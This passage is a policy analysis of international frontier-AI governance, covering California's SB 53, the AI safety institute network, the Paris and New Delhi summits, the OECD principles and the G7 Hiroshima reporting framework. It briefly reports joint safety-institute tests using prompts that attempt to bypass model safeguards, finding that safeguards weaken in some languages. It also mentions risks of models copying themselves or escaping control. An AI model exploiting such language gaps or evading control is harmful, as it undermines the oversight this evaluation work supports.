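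California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with its reasons, much as the companies had promised at Seoul.

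The law still lets each company choose its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Many frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which would make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that a company had broken its promises. Fines also give companies a reason to promise less. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too, and New York's requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

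Both sets of rules have documented links to company practice. Siméon Campos of SaferAI said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that the code's "safety and security frameworks" are the companies' existing policies under another name. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of their bill that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all reported consistently. The Seoul commitments helped spread that practice from three companies to twelve, which gave legislators a more widespread practice to build on.

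It is harder to show that the Seoul text directly influenced the statutes. The EU code's rules on risk levels resemble the Seoul paragraph on thresholds, but the drafters could have taken them from the older company policies. In its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 had also asked developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the summits' scientific report and one of the working groups that drafted the EU code, but this shows only that some of the same people were involved. Without the Seoul summit, Europe and California might still have written similar rules, perhaps with fewer examples to draw on.

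Britain made the clearest attempt to turn the commitments themselves into law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes press reports that the government wanted a bill to make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding. Although Britain had co-hosted the summit where the companies made the commitments, it had not passed such a bill when California acted.

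### The network of AI safety institutes

Company frameworks depend on tests, and governments need their own way to judge those tests. In Seoul, the leaders attached a statement on cooperation in AI safety science to their declaration. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has published the text. The leaders wanted the new national institutes to work together so that results from one country would be useful in another.

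The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only founding member that had not joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul. China was not a member, and the network's membership was roughly the same as that of the testing group at Bletchley.

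The network has used its joint tests mainly to study how to test models. In the first, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This is a problem for any future regulator because a company could pass a test in one country and fail what is supposed to be the same test in another.

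In a larger exercise in 2025, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers. A model that appears safe in English may be less safe for many of its users in other languages, and automatic grading may fail to detect this.

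The members then turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Again, the members were more interested in methodological problems than in ranking the models.

This work is useful groundwork for common standards, but it is far from regulation. The first two exercises tested models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. The network can't demand access to an unreleased model or delay a release if a test goes badly. Its members can only report the results to their governments, which may or may not have such powers.

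In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute took over as coordinator. The new name is a fair description of their joint work and leaves out the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

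## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: wider agendas and different signatories

The summits were moving away from the word "safety". France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. Both drew participants from more than 100 countries and had broad agendas that included jobs, energy and scientific research. China endorsed both declarations. The United States and Britain refused to sign the French declaration but endorsed the Indian one, which made even fewer demands on governments.

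### What the Paris statement contained

Governments set out six priorities in the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full. They wanted to widen access to AI, make it open, ethical and safe, encourage innovation without letting a few companies dominate the market, improve its effects on work, limit its environmental cost, and coordinate international governance. (The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is a different document.)

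Some of these priorities came with projects. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", to help with data, computing power and technical training. Governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, in partnership with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs. The statement includes no budget or deadline for any of this. In it, governments also renewed their promise to start the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN scientific panel.

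Safety takes up one short paragraph, in which governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on AI's risks to "information integrity". The word "frontier", which had defined the subject at Bletchley, does not appear in the statement.

The breadth of the agenda was mainly France's choice, and the timing makes the new American administration an unlikely cause. The EU's member states had approved the text by 6 February, less than three weeks after that administration took office and five days before Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris. American negotiators may have influenced some of the wording before that approval.

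### Two refusals

The American government declined to explain why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans disliked the wording, including its references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vance's speech on 11 February is the best public evidence of their thinking.

Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that the United States would keep its technology the "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep American AI free of ideological bias, and protect American workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He complained that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said America would not accept this. He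 criticised two EU laws by name, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, which covers data protection.

In his most serious argument, Vance said that the companies asking for safety rules were often those that already dominated the market, and that governments should ask whom the rules would serve. This is a reasonable worry about broad laws, because a large company can afford lawyers and a start-up often can't. It applies less well to rules for frontier models. The EU's duties for the riskiest models and California's law both focus on the largest developers, so they mostly burden the incumbents Vance had in mind.

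Vance called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. He also warned other countries against partnering with "authoritarian regimes" that sell cheap, subsidised technology, apparently meaning China.

Britain's stated reasons for not signing were almost the opposite of America's. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest."

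Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, thought the refusal to sign risked Britain's credibility as a leader on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

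Britain was right to object that the Paris text has very little on national security. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has less on security and nothing on how to organise global governance. Either the government's expectations had fallen or it had other reasons for not signing in Paris. Britain also made the same choice as the United States both times, as one would expect if it were following Washington, though it could have reached the same decisions for its own reasons.

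China's motives for signing in Paris can only be inferred. The statement supported talks at the UN, where China likes to discuss AI governance, and put no limits on Chinese companies. Once the United States had refused, signing also let China appear the more cooperative of the two powers without giving up much. Chinese organisations were prominent at the summit. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the China AI Safety and Development Association launched at the Paris summit with much publicity.

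### The New Delhi Declaration

India organised its declaration around seven themes, which it called chakras. Under each theme, governments stated what they agreed was important and acknowledged one or more voluntary initiatives. The table is based on the text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Theme | What governments agreed was important | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|---|
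| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to connectivity and the basic resources for AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including of open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry-led measures and suitable policy frameworks | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
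| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Wider access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging practical experience |
| Human capital | Training for workers, officials and the public | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI systems that use less energy | Guiding principles and a playbook on resilient infrastructure |

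The governments only "take note" of most of these initiatives. In diplomatic language, this means they acknowledge that a document exists without committing to use it. Nobody promised money, computing power or a date.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. The National (2026) gave the first count of endorsers as 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days, and *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reported an official total of 91 on 24 February. The foreign ministry's undated list has one more name.

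The signatories include Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and the United States. These rival governments could all endorse the text because it required very little of them.

### Why the United States and China both endorsed it

The American endorsement surprised some observers because the same administration had refused the Paris statement and left several multilateral organisations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from the repeated use of "voluntary" and "non-binding" that Washington may be open to loose cooperation, even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

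That can only be part of the explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The wording had also changed. The New Delhi text omitted "sustainable" and "inclusive", to which the Americans had reportedly objected, as well as "governance", "gender" and "human rights". India put energy under the heading of efficiency and affordability and did not mention climate. The governments also promised to respect "national sovereignty" and endorsed the wide adoption of AI, which the United States wanted because its companies sell so much of it.

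Diplomacy probably played a part as well. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips. Nolan describes this as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over Russian oil. Endorsing India's declaration allowed the United States to reciprocate without conceding much.

The declaration was easy for China to accept. Its delegation, led by Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke in favour of open-source AI and closer cooperation on governance, according to IAPS. The declaration refers favourably to open-source applications, and its emphasis on access fits the Chinese premier's description of AI as a "public good" for developing countries. China would have struggled to explain a refusal to those countries. It made fewer speeches and announcements than in Paris, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese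 New Year holiday.

### The American rejection of global governance

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi. He said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He went further than Vance, who had wanted friendlier international rules.

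Kratsios argued that AI policy had to be local because it had to serve the needs of particular people. He said international bodies would add bureaucracy, and centralised control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny. He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" would protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had left unused for decades out of fear, and he accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining a "general atmosphere of fear". He was pleased that the summits had moved from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but wondered whether the change was more than cosmetic.

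The argument for local rules works for AI whose harms stay local but is weak for frontier models. Kratsios did not say how local governance would protect people from a model built and tested in another country.

He offered American technology in place of global rules. He said that real "AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best available systems, and that no country could build everything itself. The United States would help leading companies in other countries combine their products with American ones, offer loans and other finance to developing countries, and send technical volunteers through a new Tech Corps. It would also support industry-led standards for AI agents. So the administration accepts that some standards should cross borders, but it wants companies to lead in writing them.

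IAPS contrasts the American idea of sovereignty with India's, which meant developing its own AI, and with France's, which meant independence from a few powerful companies. According to Nolan, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned in New Delhi that countries needed control of "the turn-on and turn-off button". A government that uses American models in its hospitals may lose the service if the supplier withdraws it, even if the data is kept at home.

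At the summit, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international body for AI similar to the IAEA, although the US government had just ruled out that kind of institution. OpenAI had made the same proposal in 2023.

### Milder promises from companies

The companies' promises changed in the same way as the governments'. At Seoul, developers had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop if they could not keep risks below them. In New Delhi, India announced the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover how people use AI and how well it works in different languages.

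The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. All seven foreign companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies study | Whether a model could cause severe harm | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
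| What they publish | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Anonymised, aggregated findings on use |
| What could stop a release | Risk above the company's threshold | Nothing in the commitments |

The usage data could give officials information they need to judge AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, since companies know far more than governments about which tasks people give to AI. But if a company publishes only summaries of its own data, outsiders can do little to check them.

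The second commitment could also help with safety. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, companies agreed to help develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing in under-represented languages, with "flexibility" over their methods. The AI safety institutes had already found that safeguards vary with the language, so better tests in Telugu, for example, could reveal weak safeguards as well as bad grammar. But the stated aim is only to make AI more useful and accessible, so a company could keep its promise without testing any safeguards.

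IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat from Seoul, while acknowledging that Seoul's had limited practical effect. The New Delhi document did not cancel the earlier promises, but the host government asked for less this time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, was more hopeful. He told Nolan that any commitments at all were "a good sign" and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

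### Three texts on severe risk

The change is clearest in the passages on safety. The table sets the three governments' declarations side by side.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest wording on severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" |
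| Specific dangers | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation | Damage to information integrity | None |
| Response | Shared research on frontier risks and separate national policies | Further work on transparency, with praise for the earlier summits | Voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" |

The Bletchley declaration described how severe the harm from AI could be and some of the ways it might happen. The Paris statement mentioned one much milder danger and referred to the earlier summits for the rest. The New Delhi declaration described no harms and did not use the words "risk" or "safety". IAPS points out that it also did not mention frontier AI.

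The Bletchley Declaration still stands and governments can quote it, but diplomats usually start from the most recent text that everyone has accepted. A government that wants talks in Geneva to cover loss of control over AI will have to put the subject back on the agenda, possibly over American objections.

### Was safety lost, or were poorer countries heard at last?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk see the change as a failure. In New Delhi, Altman said that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, could arrive within five years. IAPS contrasts these forecasts with the mild declaration. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors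 with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these concerns reached the official outcome.

Others see the shift towards adoption as a correction. New Delhi was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread desire to take part in AI, and to a fear that costs, regulation or unsuitable systems would leave many countries out. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that it was good for the world to see AI as more than a race between the United States and China, and that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of a two-country race. The Carnegie Endowment similarly describes the series as moving from existential risk to the "real-world impact" of AI.

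The lists of signatories give this view some support. Three countries in sub-Saharan Africa joined the Bletchley Declaration, six signed in Paris and ten endorsed the New Delhi text. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the region's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list.

What those countries received offers less support for it. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI, and Nolan faults the declaration for avoiding this fact. The Paris statement had at least called for "avoiding market concentration". The governments at New Delhi endorsed affordable access, but no country with spare computing power agreed to share it.

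The largest sums announced at the summit were investments in India. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion over two years. The conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio, pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035. These investments may help India a great deal, but they don't help Mozambique or Nepal, which both endorsed the declaration.

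Both readings are partly right. Severe risk disappeared from the governments' joint text, and more poor countries took part in writing about what they wanted from AI. But including those countries' priorities did not require dropping severe risk. A declaration could have covered both cheap access and dangerous capabilities. Poorer countries have their own reasons to care about dangerous capabilities; for example, an engineered pandemic would probably do most damage where hospitals are weakest.

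More likely, India wanted as many signatures as possible, including the American one, and left out anything that might deter a country from signing. Safety was still discussed elsewhere at the event. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report*, and several panels discussed how to test models that had outgrown existing benchmarks, according to Brookings. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) describes the change as a reframing of safety as "secure and trusted AI". This fits the heading, but the text beneath it contains little of what "safety" meant at Bletchley.

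### Who got into the room

India opened its summit to the public, and a senior official, S. Krishnan, said this was a deliberate attempt to make the series more democratic. Attendance estimates range from 300,000 (Brookings) to 600,000 (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*), compared with about 150 people at Bletchley.

Attending the summit did not guarantee a say in it. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, complained that civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She said this on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

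The complaint is about influence as well as manners. Karen Hao, a journalist on the same panel, warned that companies were gaining control over what terms like "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean. The definition of sovereignty matters because a country could meet the one in Kratsios's speech by buying American systems. Alanoca and Okolo add that a government cannot audit a proprietary system on which it builds essential services. Campaigners and independent researchers are the most likely to raise such objections, but in New Delhi many of them met at events outside the main programme.

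Alanoca and Okolo want the Geneva summit to involve civil society groups in designing its agenda, to be held on dates that suit people from different parts of the world, and to support participants who would struggle with visas or Swiss prices.

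## The OECD principles and the G7 Hiroshima Process

The New Delhi declaration won the support of 90 countries because it committed them to very little. The OECD and the G7 have mostly started with a smaller group, which agrees on a fairly exact text that other governments can then adopt. This approach has worked best for the modest task of defining an AI system, and legislators in Europe and the United States have copied the resulting definition into law. It has worked less well for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, partly because the companies' own reports reveal little about whether they follow it.

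### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, more than four years before the Bletchley summit. Five of them are for anyone who builds or runs AI. Under these, AI systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be open enough for people to understand and challenge their results, and be secure and safe. The organisations behind the systems should also be accountable for how they work. The other five principles are for governments and cover matters such as research funding, training and international cooperation. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the principles, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore have done so.

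The G20 was the first large group to borrow from the OECD principles. At Osaka in June 2019, its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from them, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which belongs to the OECD, so China accepted within weeks a set of principles on which it had had no vote. Accepting them committed China to little, because the principles are general and no one checks whether a government follows them. The G20 supported the five principles for AI itself but only took note of the five for governments.

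OECD ministers revised the principles in May 2024 to reflect technological and policy developments, particularly generative AI (Kowalski and Mackenzie, 2024, *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*). The new version has more on false information and the environment. It also adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

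### A definition that legislators copied

The G20 adopted the OECD's principles but not its definition of an AI system, which has had more effect on law than the principles have. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By 2023 this no longer fitted the technology well, because chatbots mostly write text and may pick up objectives from their training data that no person wrote down.

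The OECD therefore adopted a new definition on 8 November 2023. In the wording published in CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which now include "content". The EU's legislators understand the word "infers" to exclude software that only carries out rules a person has written. For example, a program that multiplies income by a fixed tax rate would not count as an AI system, but one that has learned from old tax returns whom to audit would.

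| Law or treaty | Year | Words shared with the OECD definition |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act | 2021 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (the 2019 wording) |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | The same phrase and nearly all the rest of the definition |
| Colorado's AI Act | 2024 | "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" |
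| California's Senate Bill 53 | 2025 | "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" |

The resemblance is deliberate. In the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's legislators wrote that their definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". But most EU countries belong to the OECD and were negotiating the Act when the OECD changed its wording, so to some extent the same governments were writing both definitions. Colorado and California are better evidence that the definition spread because people found it useful. No one obliged state legislators to use it, and adopting an agreed definition saved them from having to argue over one.

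A legislature gives up almost nothing by copying a definition, because it can still attach whatever duties it likes, as the EU and California have done in very different laws. Companies benefit when the definition is similar in each market. But a copied definition doesn't change when the original does, so the American act of 2021 kept the 2019 wording after the OECD had replaced it.

### The Hiroshima Process

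Japan started the Hiroshima Process when it hosted the G7 summit in May 2023. *The Gender Code* (2025) describes its four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, a set of guiding principles, a code of conduct, and joint projects on tools and good practice. The G7 leaders published the code on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

The twelve guiding principles are for everyone involved with advanced AI, including those who only use it. The code gives developers more detailed advice in eleven actions. These include looking for risks before and after releasing a system, publishing its abilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, protecting the model's weights, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and safeguarding personal data and intellectual property. The risks listed include models that help with biological weapons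 or copy themselves. The code has no penalties and no thresholds at which a developer must stop. Companies did not promise to set such thresholds until the Seoul summit.

At first the G7 also had no way to find out whether anyone followed the code. Its ministers promised in March 2024 to develop some form of monitoring. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, tested it that summer and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives this history and describes the questionnaire, which has 39 questions in seven sections. ("HAIP" stands for the Hiroshima AI Process.) The questions cover, for example, how an organisation classifies risks, tests a system before release and protects privacy. Organisations answer mostly in their own words, at whatever length they choose, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

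### Who has filed a report

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from the second, which used a revised questionnaire (version 2.0). About 44 organisations have taken part, many of them in both rounds. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each filed twice. Google filed in 2025 and is probably the unnamed American organisation on the 2026 list. Amazon filed only in the first round, and Cohere only in the second.

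Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed a report, although Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 when the OECD (2026) launched it in May. Six months later, only about twenty of those organisations had used it.

No Chinese developer is on the list, and under the rules of the first round none could have been. An organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD principles, and China met none of these conditions. The rule also shut out some of the G7's own supporters. Bogen and colleagues identify 13 countries, among them Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments had joined the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, an association of governments that support its aims, but whose organisations could not file. (They add that three of the 13, Bulgaria,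 Croatia and Cyprus, might qualify through the EU.)

The organisations that file reports vary widely and include the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that has filed twice. Recruitment seems to depend heavily on the host government. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 25 reports. French organisations filed none in the first round and ten in the second, which began in Paris during France's G7 presidency. No organisation based in Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has filed.

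### What the reports reveal

The OECD does not verify the reports, and it warns that filing one does not certify that an organisation follows the code. Their value therefore depends on how much organisations disclose and whether outsiders can check it.

Bogen and colleagues carried out the fullest independent review. They read the 24 reports published by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so the reports were hard to compare. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate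 what they already did from what they planned.

The review attributes part of this to the questions, many of which amounted to "Does your organization do X?" It also found that some of the companies best able to give details gave fewer, and relied on documents they had already published. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which published the review, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. Those ties would more likely have softened the criticisms of the companies, so they do little to weaken them.

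The OECD (2025) was more positive about the first 20 reports. It found that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to assess and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. But it relied on the firms' own accounts, and large firms have more staff to write them. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that the answers in the same analysis varied widely, and that companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If so, some of the effects credited to the voluntary code may be due to binding law.

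Anthropic's first report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), shows the problem. Its whole answer to the question of how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development is one sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's own website, the Transparency Hub. Of the report's 39 answers, one is the single word "yes" and 36 refer the reader to that site.

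According to the report itself, Anthropic used incident reports, including other organisations', to help identify risks, taught all new staff about its safety policy, and had signed an agreement with other frontier developers to share information about threats. The report does not include the level of risk the company would refuse to accept, what any test found, or whether any safeguard worked. Some of that information may be on the website, which the company can change at any time. Someone comparing Anthropic's practices in 2025 with those in 2027 could not rely on the OECD's copy.

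OpenAI answered the same question at much greater length. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before its release. This is more informative, and in principle someone could check it. But the answer doesn't include what the testers found, so the reader must again go to another document. The two reports show that OpenAI wrote more than Anthropic, but not that it tested its models more thoroughly. The OECD's claim that the reports offer "unprecedented insight into the inner workings of the AI industry" is hard to accept on this evidence.

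Filling in the form may do more good inside a company than outside it. Organisations told Bogen and colleagues that it helped them clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. But participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring or ranking the reports.

Version 2.0 deals with some of these complaints. It has a simpler structure, covers AI agents, and separates the questions for companies that develop models from those for companies that build applications or use them. But *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that the OECD still does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard is meant to reduce which risk. This is a serious omission because a company could describe its risk management at length without naming a single risk. The same analysis found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies had publicly reported some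 safeguards against AI risks but rarely linked a safeguard to a specific risk. They are unlikely to start doing so in a questionnaire that does not ask them to.

### Defining and recording AI incidents

Incident reports would be a useful check on what companies write about themselves, but governments have to agree on what to count before they can collect reports from many countries. In May 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. For example, if a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose, the event is a hazard if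 a nurse notices in time and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill.

The four harms closely resemble those in the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, already included injury, damage to property or the environment, and disruption of infrastructure, so this time the OECD probably borrowed from the EU.

The OECD also runs a public monitor that automatically searches news reports for AI incidents and hazards. It can cover many countries without waiting for their governments to pass reporting laws, but it misses whatever journalists haven't found out, such as a model misbehaving inside a company's own systems when nobody tells the press. In 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria, which governments can use in their own reporting systems. The format could make the reports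 that California, New York and the EU now require easier to compare.

### How the Global Partnership on AI joined the OECD

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical AI projects. The OECD hosted its secretariat from the start, and the two bodies did similar work with many of the same governments. In July 2024 they merged their AI work under the Partnership's name, with support from OECD staff. Every member of either body takes part on an equal footing, and there were 44 member countries at the time of the merger.

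The merger gave India, Serbia and a few other non-member countries a formal place in the OECD's AI work. India's membership is enough to make the Indian company Infosys eligible to file a Hiroshima report, and it has filed two. According to the OECD, ministers at a recent meeting listed wider participation in the reporting framework among the Partnership's priorities.

### What the G7 decided at Evian

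In a declaration issued in Paris on 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) praised the Hiroshima Process's revised questionnaire as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" and called for wider participation. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7's leaders did not mention the process in their texts when they met at Evian, in France, less than three weeks later.

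The leaders were more worried about access to American models. On 12 June, three days before the summit, Anthropic had shut down two frontier models worldwide, without notice, on the US government's orders. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that the shutdown made the other members realise how much they depended on the United States. On the last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and executives from other countries' AI companies joined the leaders for a working session.

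In a short passage on frontier AI in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including for the financial system, jobs and productivity. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. Bitter adds that the leaders agreed to share data and work towards common methods of assessing AI models, but that promise is not in this passage.

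They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give other countries access to advanced American models, but techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported no agreement on it. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) says the summit did not address how American and Chinese models are used in other member countries. The leaders mainly gave more work to officials who were already meeting, which is a thin result for a group that includes the country with the most frontier developers.

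The G7's digital ministers returned to the subject of severe risk when they met online in October. France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models that covered misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The statement was far more specific than the New Delhi declaration. The ministers discussed what developers should do before and after release, and the statement called for a common approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It mentioned a dedicated high-level group as one option for better coordination, but the ministers did not set one up, according to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The United States took part in the meeting and will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, so it will have considerable influence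 over whether such a group meets.

### Few seats, faster agreement

Most countries belong to neither the OECD nor the G7. Bitter questions whether a G7 framework without China can claim universal legitimacy. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, accepts that a more flexible G7 may respond faster and deliver more, but sees "profound questions about legitimacy, representation, and the future direction of global governance". France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to discussions at Evian, but when the digital ministers met in October, the same five countries joined only the session on protecting children online, not the one on frontier AI.

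Defenders of small groups can point out that they work quickly and do not bind outsiders. The G7 wrote its code in under six months, which would be hard to imagine with 193 governments negotiating. Many outsiders have still chosen to support the result. By August 2026, the Friends Group had 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬. An article published by the OECD compares the Hiroshima Process to early internet bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose voluntary arrangements gradually became reference points for everyone.

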